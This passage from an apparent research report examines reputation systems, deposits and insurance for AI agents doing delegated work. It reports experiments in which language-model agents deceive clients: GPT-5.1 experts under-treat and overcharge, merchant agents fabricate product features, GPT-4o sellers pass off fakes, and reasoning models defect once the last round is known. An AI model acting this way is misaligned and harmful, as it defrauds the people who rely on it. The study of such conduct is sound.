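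A companion standard, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), sets out checks on a registered agent's contract code, web application and wallet, among other things. Those checks could expose an insecure agent, but a secure agent can still write a careless briefing. CryptoSlate notes that ERC-8004 records validators' verdicts without ensuring that they are honest, so a delegator would also need some way to judge the validators.

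### One record per agent, or several

An agent's ERC-8004 reputation stays on the blockchain where it was earned. The developer who proposed *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* has one agent with identities on three blockchains, each with a separate reputation and no proof that they belong to the same agent. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and there was almost no correlation (0.05) between their scores on the two. An agent with a bad record on one blockchain can therefore start again on another. Linking the records would make that harder, but Xiong and colleagues advise waiting until each registry is more reliable, because linking them now would let fake praise from the weakest registry spread to the rest.

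OKX presents a shared reputation record as the main advantage of the marketplace it opened in June 2026. Each agent has one lasting identity, and its reputation builds up across all its work, from small jobs paid instantly to larger projects where the marketplace holds the money until delivery. The Block reports that OKX calls this unique because most platforms accept only one kind of payment or keep separate records for each.

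With a single record, an agent can't hide its failures in one kind of work from clients who hire it for another. But it can use a good record in small jobs to win large ones, as the value-imbalance cheats did in Kerr and Cohen's simulation. To guard against this, clients would need to see the size and type of each past job, not just a total. Even with one identity per agent, owners who can freely open accounts for new agents could still replace an identity that has a bad record or use Sybil accounts to praise their own agents.

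An exchange can prevent this more easily than an open registry can, because it controls who opens an account. It could tie every agent to a verified customer and treat all of that customer's agents as one party, much as Friedman and Resnick's intermediary issues one name per participant. OKX tested the marketplace in a closed beta with 50 service providers, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. A closed beta provides little evidence about fraud by strangers, because the operator decides who takes part. A more useful test would compare how often clients lost money to highly rated agents and to new ones after the marketplace opened to everyone.

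## Whether language-model agents behave better when their reputation is at stake

A reputation system can protect a delegator by directing work away from agents with bad records and by deterring cheating among agents that want to keep a good record. Deterrence works only if agents respond to the prospect of losing business, and language models don't always respond to incentives as a profit-seeking firm would. In experiments so far, they have often reacted to other agents' records. There is much less evidence that they behave better to protect their own, and the wording of their instructions has usually mattered more than whether their reputation was at stake.

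### Helping strangers who have helped others

A donor game tests whether agents will give something up to help strangers. Recipients cannot return the favour directly, so a donor benefits only if others help it because helping has earned it a good reputation. This is called indirect reciprocity.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave 12 agents 10 units each. In every round the agents met in new pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice as much. The donor saw how much the recipient had given when it was last a donor, how much the recipient's partner in that round had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. After 12 rounds the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

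Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, on average. GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement. Cooperation developed in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54% of its units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that when a population starts below some threshold, its agents end up giving little to one another, though five runs are too few to establish that.

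In another version of the experiment, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents ended up richer on average, GPT-4o agents changed little, and Gemini agents became much poorer because they punished in 14% of encounters. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so if punishment helped them, it must have been mainly as a threat.

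These models are now old, but the game shows what reputation requires to work. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which a donor gives up *c* to give the recipient a benefit *b*, and each agent alternates between the two roles. If everyone knows which round is the last, no selfish agent will give in that round, because no later partner can react. Selfish agents then have no reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first round. They also refuse to give if only the two parties learn what the donor did, since those two never meet again.

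If the game has no known end and everybody hears what each donor did, helping can pay. A donor that helps loses *c* now but can expect *b* in the next round, so helping is worthwhile if

γ × *b* ≥ *c*,

where γ is how much a dollar in the next round is worth today. If help costs $1 and is worth $5 to the recipient, γ has to be at least 0.2. But it is also stable for everyone to refuse, since no single agent gains by being the only one that helps. The proof therefore shows only that cooperation is possible, which is weaker than an incentive guarantee.

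Zhu and colleagues then tested eight models in the game without a known end and told the agents to maximise their own long-run earnings. In one version, each recipient posted a public message about its donor in one of five tones, from approving to critical. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | Without public messages | With public messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
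| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

This is the best evidence in these games that language-model agents behave better when others will hear about it. The last four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, followed the theory closely. When the agents knew which round was the last, these models mostly refused to help even with public messages, while some chat models kept helping. A sub-agent that reasons this way would protect its reputation while it expected more business, but might cheat once it planned to leave the market.

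The messages also remained useful when some agents were dishonest. When two attackers never helped, praised each other and criticised everyone else, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers under most models. However, the recipient of a donation always knows whether it received anything, whereas the coffee importer often couldn't tell a careless briefing from a good one. Its agent might therefore post sincere praise for bad work.

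### Weaker results in other games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared reputation with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. It used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to cheat even though all would do better by cooperating. The players ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and each had to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

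| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One game between strangers | 0.07 |
| New partners, with each partner's recent record | 0.32 |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A third party that can play for those who ask it to | 0.70 |
| Agreed payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be stable under every arrangement except the first, so theory doesn't explain why reputation did so badly. For reputation, the strictest version of the proof requires the longer records. The models seem to have had trouble using the records. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, even though a good reputation is worth less when the game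 is likely to end sooner.

Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to work out for itself what a list of past moves means. The agents also had no way to agree on how to interpret such a list. That could explain why reputation worked better for Zhu and colleagues, whose agents received a judgement in words ("this donor behaved badly") rather than just a record of moves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these messages with a 0 or 1 that had no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. Tewolde cautions that the comparison covers only one or two versions of each arrangement, so a better-designed reputation system might rank higher.

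Reputation might also have more effect if agents can refuse to deal with each other. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, let agents choose their partners. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to tell other agents and whether to keep the partner. Agents with good reputations formed lasting clusters and cut off those that exploited them, while cooperation collapsed in populations without the reputation system. These results call for caution because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the population included some altruistic agents from the start. The agents also preferred to pass on good news, so a delegator that relied on them might not hear the warnings it needed most.

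The newest models can at least distinguish one agent's record from its group's. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them divide ten points. Of 15 OpenAI models, 11 favoured an outsider who had been generous over a member of their own group who had been stingy, while the four smallest favoured the group member. The strongest models in the study, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually split the points evenly when the history came from ordinary play.

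Chen also found that agents favor their own group less when they can keep points for themselves. When they couldn't keep any, a group name alone typically led them to give a member of their own group about six points more than an outsider. When they could, the difference fell to about two. Results from games in which agents give up nothing by being honest may therefore not carry over to paid work. Chen's main tests also measure how an agent treats others with good or bad records, whereas a delegator needs to know how the agent behaves when its own record is at stake.

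### A repair market with GPT-5.1

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) came closer to the coffee importer's problem by simulating a market for credence services. Four experts competed for four clients, and all eight were GPT-5.1 agents. Each client had a problem that was equally likely to be small or big, and only the expert could tell which.

| | Cheap treatment | Full treatment |
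|---|---|---|
| Cost to the expert | $2 | $6 |
| Small problem | Solved | Solved |
| Big problem | Not solved | Solved |

The experts first posted a price for each treatment. After seeing the prices, each client either chose an expert or stayed away and received $1.60. Clients who chose an expert had to accept whatever treatment and bill followed. A solved problem was worth $10 to the client, but the client had to pay even if the problem wasn't solved, which was worth nothing. An expert without clients earned nothing.

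An expert could under-treat (give the cheap treatment for a big problem), over-treat (give the full treatment for a small one) or overcharge (give the cheap treatment and bill for the full one). Erlei and Meub tested two rules that limited this. "Verifiability" let clients see which treatment they had received, which prevented overcharging. "Liability" required the expert to solve the problem, which prevented under-treatment.

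If everyone is selfish and rational, experts in a market without verifiability or liability will always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. A client then has a 50% chance of gaining $10, which is worth $5 on average. It gets $1.60 by staying away, so it will pay at most $3.40. Competition pushes the price down to $3, and the market as a whole earns $12 a round. With verifiability, an expert can set prices that earn it the same profit on both treatments, such as $3 and $7, to show that it has no reason to cheat. All problems get the right treatment, and the market earns $24, the most possible. Liability should also lead to $24.

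Erlei and Meub gave the experts four instructions. Some received no objective. Others were told to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the client, or maximise the combined payoff of both.

### One round

The first experiment ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rule and instruction. Without either rule, the market mostly collapsed. Experts that had no objective or maximised their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price, which averaged $7 or $8, and they attracted no clients. Clients also avoided the fair-minded experts, which were mostly honest but charged $4 and $8. Only the experts that maximised the combined payoff attracted clients, and they charged $2 and $6.

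Verifiability made less difference than it should have. Experts that maximised their own payoff charged $5 for the cheap treatment and $9 for the expensive one, making a $3 profit on either, but no clients came. The clients may have been right to stay away, because cheating was still widespread among these experts. Experts with no objective charged $4 and $7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, yet every client came.

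Under liability, every client took part, whatever the experts' instructions. Experts that maximised their own payoff charged $8 for either treatment and kept most of the gain, but every client had its problem solved. This follows almost directly from the rule, since the simulation made under-treatment impossible. In a real market, somebody has to prove that the expert failed, which Erlei and Meub acknowledge is often impossible for credence services.

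Instructions to care about others nearly eliminated dishonesty in this single round, where no future business was at stake. The main exception was some over-treatment by fair-minded experts.

### Sixteen rounds, with and without reputation

In the second experiment, each market kept the same eight agents for 16 rounds, and each condition had 15 markets. Erlei and Meub left out liability because it had already solved the problem. In markets with reputation, experts kept the same label in every round, so clients could remember how each expert had treated them. In the other markets, the labels changed every round. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) ran nearly the same experiment with people, and the table includes their results.

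| Clients see the treatment? | Experts' objective | Under-treatment, no reputation | Under-treatment, reputation | Market income per round, no reputation | Market income per round, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None given | 100% | 87% | $14.6 | $20.2 |
| No | Own payoff | 100% | 100% | $15.2 | $9.8 |
| No | Fairness | 2% | 5% | $22.2 | $21.4 |
| No | Combined payoff | 6% | 3% | $21.7 | $21.4 |
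| No | (People) | 73% | 64% | $14.3 | $14.4 |
| Yes | None given | 100% | 99% | $8.0 | $15.2 |
| Yes | Own payoff | 97% | 100% | $9.9 | $12.6 |
| Yes | Fairness | 0% | 2% | $19.6 | $21.0 |
| Yes | Combined payoff | 3% | 13% | $23.5 | $21.2 |
| Yes | (People) | 53% | 36% | $16.6 | $18.0 |

Prices fell over the first few rounds and most clients began to take part, but fraud continued. Reputation noticeably reduced under-treatment only when experts had no objective and clients couldn't see the treatment, but in that case the share of clients overcharged rose from 62% to 100%. Among people, reputation reduced both kinds of fraud.

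Reputation's effects look larger in both directions when measured by income. With experts that maximised their own payoff and clients that couldn't see the treatment, market income was a third lower with reputation. The four clients together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, when they could have had $102 by staying at home. The difference in market income probably came from the mix of problems rather than from reputation. If half the problems are small, an expert that always gives the cheap treatment produces a gain of only $3 per visit, so four clients can't bring the market more than $12 a round on average. The markets without reputation could have earned $15.2 only if their clients had unusually many small problems. The reported prices and profits imply that about 69% of visits in those markets were for small problems, against 48% in the markets with reputation. With an equal mix, both kinds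 of market would have earned between $10 and $11.

Public reputation scores may still work despite these results. Reputation here was each client's private memory, so an expert that cheated one client could still look blameless to the other three. All the agents also knew that the sixteenth round was the last. Under Zhu and colleagues' analysis, either condition can be enough to remove a selfish agent's reason to protect its reputation, and Erlei and Meub's own theory predicts that reputation should have no effect. The people in the earlier experiment also knew which round was last, but reputation still made them somewhat more honest.

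Private memory could have mattered more if clients had acted on it. A client whose problem remained unsolved knew that it had gained nothing from the treatment, which was some evidence of under-treatment. But clients mostly chose experts by price and kept returning to those that cheated them, so experts lost little by cheating.

### Honesty by instruction

The experts' objectives mattered far more than reputation in this market. Telling experts to care about fairness or the combined payoff reduced under-treatment from nearly 100% to 13% or less in every version of the 16-round market. This supports relying on agents' cooperative dispositions.

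Dispositions have one clear advantage over incentives. No realistic penalty would deter a sub-agent from making the $23 judgement carelessly, because nobody is likely to detect it, but a sub-agent with an honest disposition would still do the work properly.

But the sub-agent's owner chooses its instructions and bears any losses from its generosity. In the 16-round markets without verifiability, the four experts that maximised the combined payoff lost about $60 between them. Fair-minded experts roughly broke even or made a modest profit, but they over-treated 25 to 39% of small problems. An owner whose honest agent loses money has a reason to change the agent's instructions, and the importer wouldn't see the change.

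Competition adds to this pressure. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. With no mechanism, GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repeated games, a third party or enforceable payments, the same process raised the average payoff to at least 0.99, because cooperative models then earned more. The researchers couldn't apply this method to reputation. They conclude that in an open system, no one can count on every participant giving its agent the same moral instructions.

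A client could rely on an agent's instructions more safely if it could see them. Erlei and Meub cite an earlier experiment in which people who cared about their clients won business from selfish competitors by handing their decisions to a language model with a published objective. Among strangers, the client would also need proof that the agent ran on the published instructions and that its owner hadn't added others.

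### Merchants that invent features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents act as merchants and write product listings from real catalogues. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features along with its rivals' listings, and could add claims such as "waterproof" or "organic". The merchants were told to list only genuine features, but under competitive pressure they still fabricated features in 63 to 80% of listings.

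The pressure came from the prompt as well as the market. One version told the merchant that its only objective was to beat competitors. Another warned it not to omit anything that rivals advertised and added "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could read as covering the request for honesty. The result therefore shows only that honesty instructions often fail when the same owner also demands sales above all else, as a careless or dishonest owner might. Yang and colleagues tried other wordings of the honesty instruction, including a strict ban and an appeal to ethics. Only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty helped much, and only with GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

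Their alternative is a reputation penalty based on complaints, because the platform doesn't know which claims are true. A merchant's reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1, and the merchant sees it as a rating of up to five stars. It recovers a little each round and falls by

*c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the merchant's complaint rate, τ is the rate that the platform tolerates, and *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty.

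The tolerance, τ, protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%, so a merchant with a complaint rate of 7% lost nothing. The platform can estimate the usual level of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, if nearly honest merchants are the largest group.

The factor (1 + λ*r*) makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations, since buyers trust them more and question their claims less. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6 because they assume that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no reputation as about one with a perfect reputation. Suppose *c* is 1 and 17.5% of a merchant's buyers complain, 10 percentage points above the tolerance. A merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, or 2.3 stars, while one at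 the midpoint loses 0.28, or 1.4 stars. The platform can't measure λ from complaints alone, so it has to assume how trust affects complaining.

Yang and colleagues compared this penalty with five other rules in simulated markets of 30 merchants. It gave the best results on all four models, counting both misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under the Beta score and 91% under a constant penalty. Without the tolerance, they kept only 89%.

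### When the merchant lacks the extra prompt

In that comparison, every merchant received a note in its prompt whenever its reputation fell. The note said that the merchant's score and sales had dropped, that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you", and that it should reverse the change. A second version of the note kept reminding the merchant after its reputation had recovered.

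Yang and colleagues ran merchants under four conditions for six rounds to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the note. In two of the conditions, the merchant received a dummy note of similar length containing only a suggestion to review how it wrote its listings.

| Condition | Penalty | Note |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Dummy |
| C | Yes | Dummy |
| D | Yes | Real |

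Merchants in condition C fabricated about as much as those in B, so the penalty alone had almost no effect on their honesty. In condition D, with the lasting version of the note, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points on the two open models and by 17 and 34 points on the two closed ones. With the temporary version, merchants started fabricating again once their reputations recovered.

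Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants restrain themselves out of self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and appears only after a real loss. But the note, which is triggered by the penalty, also includes an instruction to undo the last change, and the merchant may simply be following it. When a merchant's prompt explained every round that false claims reduce sales, the merchant often reasoned about this link, but about half of the claims it added were still false.

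A hostile owner would leave the note out, and an honest one might not think to add it. The penalty would still give buyers some protection, because merchants with low ratings make fewer sales. That protection would be weaker if a merchant with a bad rating could open a new account, which this experiment doesn't test.

The four models, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were all released by mid-2025, and none of the other experiments tests this penalty on newer models. A stronger model might infer on its own that its false claims were reducing its sales, much as the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' game identified when helping would benefit them.

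A stronger model might also learn to cheat just below the tolerance. When Yang and colleagues told their merchants to do this, the merchants fabricated too much and lost their reputations. A merchant that calculated perfectly could avoid the penalty, but it would cause little harm, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm rises to about 0.09 if only 30% of misled buyers complain. If misled buyers complain barely more often than the tolerated 7.5%, the penalty stops working, because the platform can no longer tell a liar from an honest merchant. Complaints could well be that rare for a research agent that sells careless but persuasive coffee briefings.

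## Deposits that a dishonest agent forfeits

A seller with a bad rating can open a new account, but it can't recover a deposit it has forfeited. Deposits can therefore deter agents that would willingly abandon a ruined reputation. In theory, a deposit worth less than a tenth of the money at stake is sometimes enough. In a simulated market, GPT-4o sellers sold fewer fakes when they could back their claims with deposits. But a deposit deters cheating only if someone can prove it, and it does little about harm far larger than the agent's owner could pay for.

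Markets often combine deposits with escrow, in which a third party holds money until it is clear who should receive it. ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in February 2026, holds the client's payment in escrow until an evaluator releases it to the agent or refunds it. An agent that cheats loses its fee, but that is a weak penalty if it can steal more than the fee. Suppose the coffee importer gives a purchasing agent $500 to spend and promises it a $30 commission. Withholding the $30 won't stop the agent from keeping the $500, but making it forfeit a large enough deposit might.

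### Stealing now or earning fees later

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that repeatedly chooses between honest work and theft. Clients entrust it with more business as its average rating improves and its track record gets longer. If it works honestly, it earns a fee. If it steals, it takes part of what it is handling, but it forfeits its deposit, pays to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation.

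| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Share of the entrusted business that the agent can steal |
| *f* | Fee, as a share of the business |
| β | Value today of a dollar that arrives next period |
| κ | Deposit, as a share of the business |
| *a* | Cost per period of tying up one dollar of deposit |

A better reputation makes honesty more valuable to an agent because it brings in more fees, but it also makes theft more valuable because the agent holds more of its clients' money. Either effect can be stronger, and they are easiest to compare when one job barely changes the agent's reputation.

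Write *v* for the business the agent handles each period. An honest agent earns (*f* − *a*κ)*v* each period, after the cost of tying up its deposit. If its reputation hardly changes, it can expect about the same income indefinitely, which is worth (*f* − *a*κ)*v*/(1 − β) today. A thief gets (θ − κ)*v* once, plus whatever it can earn after starting again, which doesn't depend on its old reputation. The temptation to steal, meaning the value of theft minus the value of honesty, therefore rises with reputation when

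(θ − κ)(1 − β) − *f* + *a*κ > 0.

Suppose the agent can steal 70% of the business and earns a 6% fee. With no deposit and β at 0.9, the left side is 0.07 − 0.06 = +0.01, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. Raising β to 0.95 doubles the weight of future fees and lowers the left side to 0.035 − 0.06 = −0.025, which means a better reputation makes theft less tempting. With β at 0.9, a 30% deposit that costs 2% per period to tie up also makes the left side negative, at 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.006 = −0.014.

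This test shows only whether temptation rises or falls with reputation. Whether theft is profitable also depends on the cost of re-entry and the thief's later earnings. Suppose each period is a week, an agent with a perfect reputation handles $1,000 a week, a newcomer handles $10, and re-entry costs $50. These are the proportions in Gatta and colleagues' simulations. The table applies their formula for reputations that change slowly, with the same 2% cost of tying up a deposit.

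| β | Deposit | Direction test | Agent handling $300: honesty is worth | Theft is worth | Agent handling $1,000: honesty is worth | Theft is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | +0.010 | $180 | $165 | $600 | $655 |
| 0.95 | None | −0.025 | $360 | $171 | $1,200 | $661 |
| 0.9 | 10% | +0.002 | $174 | $135 | $580 | $555 |
| 0.9 | 30% | −0.014 | $162 | $75 | $540 | $355 |

In the first row, the agent with a middling reputation stays honest and the one with a perfect reputation steals. In the third row, the advantage of honesty still shrinks from $39 to $25 as reputation rises, but both agents earn more by staying honest. With these numbers, a deposit of about 7% is enough to keep every agent honest.

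The opposite happens when β is 0.95 and re-entry is free. Temptation then falls as reputation improves, but theft pays for any agent that handles less than about $266 a week. An agent handling $200 a week would earn fees worth $240 by staying honest, but stealing $140 now and then $7 a week under a series of new names would be worth $273.

The 7% figure also assumes that the agent cares about its future income. Gatta and colleagues calculate the deposit needed to deter an agent that cares only about the current period. In this example it is about 60%, or 65% if the agent plans to leave for good and so never pays to re-enter. A delegator usually can't tell whether a stranger plans to leave.

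The model also assumes that a thief always forfeits its deposit. If only one theft in ten led to forfeiture, the agent handling $1,000 with a 30% deposit would steal, because theft would be worth at least $625 to it and honesty $540.

### What the simulations found

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, without assuming that reputations change slowly. They measured the share of possible reputations at which an agent gains by stealing. Larger deposits and a higher β generally reduced this share, and with β at 0.9 a large enough deposit brought it to zero. The simple formula was almost exact when an agent's reputation changed each period by 0.1% of the gap between its old and new ratings. The formula became less accurate as that percentage rose towards 20%, and the temptation to steal then increased with reputation over some ranges and decreased over others.

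They also compared thieves that had to start again under a new name with thieves that kept the old one. Theft was generally profitable at more levels of reputation when the thief kept its name, because it also kept its long record and its average rating fell only slightly. A market should therefore close a thief's account rather than just add a bad rating to it, though the penalty is smaller if the thief can rebuild a reputation quickly.

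### When a larger deposit backfires

Deposits cost honest agents too, because they can't use the money for anything else. In the formula, a larger deposit makes temptation rise faster, or fall more slowly, as reputation grows whenever *a* is greater than 1 − β. That condition is more likely to hold for patient agents, which count the cost over many future weeks.

A deposit can weaken the incentive to be honest when tying up money is expensive. In another of Gatta and colleagues' simulated settings, the fee is 10%, the agent can steal 99%, β is 0.95 and tying up money costs 7.5% per period. If an agent handling $1,000 a week deposits $400, the deposit costs it $30 a week, which has a present value of $600, but it would forfeit only $400 by stealing. With the same re-entry cost as before, the deposit reduces the advantage of honesty from about $1,040 to $850.

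Honesty still pays in this example. For slow-moving reputations, Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never leads an honest agent to steal, provided that *a* is less than the fee. They leave open what happens when holding the deposit costs more than the fee brings in. Suppose the fee is 6%, tying up money costs 10%, and the market demands a 65% deposit. An honest agent would lose money equal to 0.5% of its business every period, while a thief that can steal 70% would still gain 5% after forfeiting its deposit, so honest agents would probably leave the market first.

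Deposits can also make honest agents less careful. In the model, an agent puts in effort to improve its rating and so win more business. A larger deposit makes the extra business less profitable, so the agent's best level of effort stays the same or falls. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. Paying interest on deposits, or accepting assets that the agent has little other use for, would reduce both problems.

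### GPT-4o sellers with money at stake

Lei and colleagues tested deposits in a market where GPT-4o played all ten sellers and all ten buyers. Each run lasted ten rounds. Sellers could make high-quality or low-quality products and advertise either kind as the other. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| | Cost to make | Price | Value to the buyer | Deposit |
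|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 | $8 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 | $2 |

In half of the comparison, reputation was the only safeguard. In the other half, sellers could also attach a "warrant" to a product, a deposit held in escrow behind the claim about its quality. A buyer could challenge the warrant for $1. If the claim was false, the seller lost the deposit and the buyer received it. The seller's profit on each sale was

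*price of the advertised quality* − *cost of the true quality* − *deposit, if a challenge succeeds*.

A seller earns $8 − $4 = $4 from an honest high-quality sale. Selling a low-quality product as high quality earns the seller $8 − $2 = $6 if nobody challenges it, but $8 − $2 − $8 = −$2 if a challenge succeeds. The buyer loses $4 on an unchallenged fake and gains $3 after a successful challenge, so challenging is well worth its $1 cost.

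If buyers challenge a fraction *p* of the fakes, a fake with a warrant earns $6 − $8*p* on average. Lei and colleagues conclude that honesty is more profitable once *p* exceeds 25%. That threshold compares the profit on single products, but a seller's budget of $18 a round could pay for nine fakes or only four real high-quality products. If deposits don't come out of that budget, nine fakes earn more than four real products unless buyers challenge at least 53% of the fakes.

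Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. In some runs, they also posted messages to the sellers to test whether financial pressure would increase cheating. One message announced higher platform fees, another warned that competitors had cut prices by 18 to 25%, and a third said an $8,400 loan payment was due with only $2,100 in the account. The table gives averages per run, first with reputation alone and then with warrants added.

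| Pressure on sellers | Fakes sold | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 → 14.0 | $1,234 → $1,625 | $776 → $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 → 0.0 | $1,506 → $1,584 | $1,432 → $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 → 8.0 | $1,449 → $1,530 | $1,351 → $1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 → 1.0 | $1,543 → $1,575 | $1,447 → $1,565 |

Without pressure, warrants cut the share of fakes among products advertised as high quality from 17% to 4%. Buyers and sellers both gained, mainly because sellers made many more real high-quality products. Warrants also reduced fraud in an earlier experiment that Lei and colleagues cite, in which language models sold to human buyers.

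Pressure doesn't seem to have increased fraud, but the pressured sellers could talk to each other and the unpressured ones couldn't, so communication may explain the difference between the two groups. The pressure messages also didn't change the market's fees, prices or debts. Under the price-war message, warrants reduced fraud only slightly, and the results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance.

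Even without pressure, fraud varied widely under reputation alone. In the comparison above, sellers sold about 46 fakes per run. In separate runs, where Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers about their plans, the sellers listed about 132. This gap is larger than the measured effect of warrants, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

It is also unclear how the warrants worked. The reported totals include no forfeited deposits. In the unpressured runs, multiplying the number of each kind of sale by its profit, with no penalties, gives exactly the reported $1,625, and the buyers' gains include no compensation. Either no challenge succeeded or the totals omit the payments. Since every product sold, sellers could have avoided the risk by selling fakes without warrants.

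The mere threat of a challenge may have deterred the sellers. But their instructions in the warrant market also stated how much they would lose by advertising "misleadingly", and that explanation may have mattered as much as the money. Yang and colleagues found something similar with merchants whose prompts explained their falling sales. GPT-4o also wasn't purely maximising profit, since everything sold whatever the seller's rating, and a seller doing so would have sold only fakes under reputation alone.

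### Proving that the agent cheated

In this market, a challenge always revealed the true quality, which no challenge could do for the coffee importer's briefing. If the research agent can save $12 by using a cheap model, a $40 deposit deters it only if the importer can prove the shortcut more than 30% of the time.

A real judge would also wrongly take deposits on some honest sales. In Lei and colleagues' market, an honest sale would then earn $4 − $8*q* and a fake $6 − $8*p*, where *q* and *p* are the chances of losing the deposit on each. Honesty earns at least as much per product only if *p* is at least 25 percentage points higher than *q*. A judge that takes deposits from 60% of cheats and 40% of honest sellers fails this test, and raising both rates by the same amount doesn't help. A larger deposit would help, but honest sellers would lose more each time the judge wrongly took it.

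Deposits are therefore most useful for work that a delegator can already check, because when the delegator discovers a bad file, the agent that supplied it loses its deposit.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

Even a judge who never errs can take only what the party at fault has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens liability for accidents. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the possible penalty as $30,000, and so takes too little care. They may also take up an activity that does more harm than good, because others bear most of the harm.

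Suppose a research agent holds confidential files for the importer. There is a 1% chance each year of a leak, which would cost the importer $100,000. Better security would cost the agent's owner $100 a year and halve that chance. It would prevent $500 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But the owner will buy it only if the owner itself would save more than $100 a year. The table shows how much the owner would save, depending on its wealth and the rules.

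| Rule | Owner with $15,000 | Owner with $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner must pay for any leak, no insurance | $75 | $200 |
| Owner must pay only if its security was poor, no insurance | $150 | $400 |
| Full insurance, cheaper with better security | $500 | $500 |
| Full insurance at one price for everyone | $0 | $0 |

A rule that punishes only carelessness works better for owners with little money, because good security then frees them from all liability. But a court has to find out what security the agent had, which is hard for a data leak and harder for a bad judgement by a model.

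A deposit of $100,000 would solve the incentive problem, but neither owner could afford it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses this difficulty for rules that require a minimum level of wealth, which keep out people who would take too little care but also some whose work is worth more than the harm it can be expected to cause. The best minimum is therefore lower than the full harm, so it only partly solves the incentive problem. Owners may also hide their assets from a court, which is one reason to hold a deposit in escrow rather than ask for proof of wealth.

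### Insurance

Insurance lets an owner cover a large loss by paying a small amount each year. With good security, fully insuring against the $100,000 leak would cost about $500 a year before the insurer's expenses, an amount both owners could afford.

However, neither would buy insurance if it cared only about its average costs. Without insurance, the owner with $15,000 can expect to lose only $150 a year, since it can't pay for the rest of the harm. With insurance, it would pay a $500 premium and $100 for security. Shavell proves that no risk-neutral party would buy insurance if its wealth is less than the harm it might cause. Parties that dislike risk may buy it, but only if they have enough wealth to protect. If delegators want insured sub-agents, they or the marketplace will often have to require insurance.

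Compulsory insurance can make behaviour better or worse. If the insurer can observe the owner's care, better security lowers the premium. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement then does better than the best minimum-wealth rule. If the insurer can't observe care, insurance may be worse than no requirement at all. In the table, the owner with $40,000 buys better security if uninsured, but not if fully insured at a flat price.

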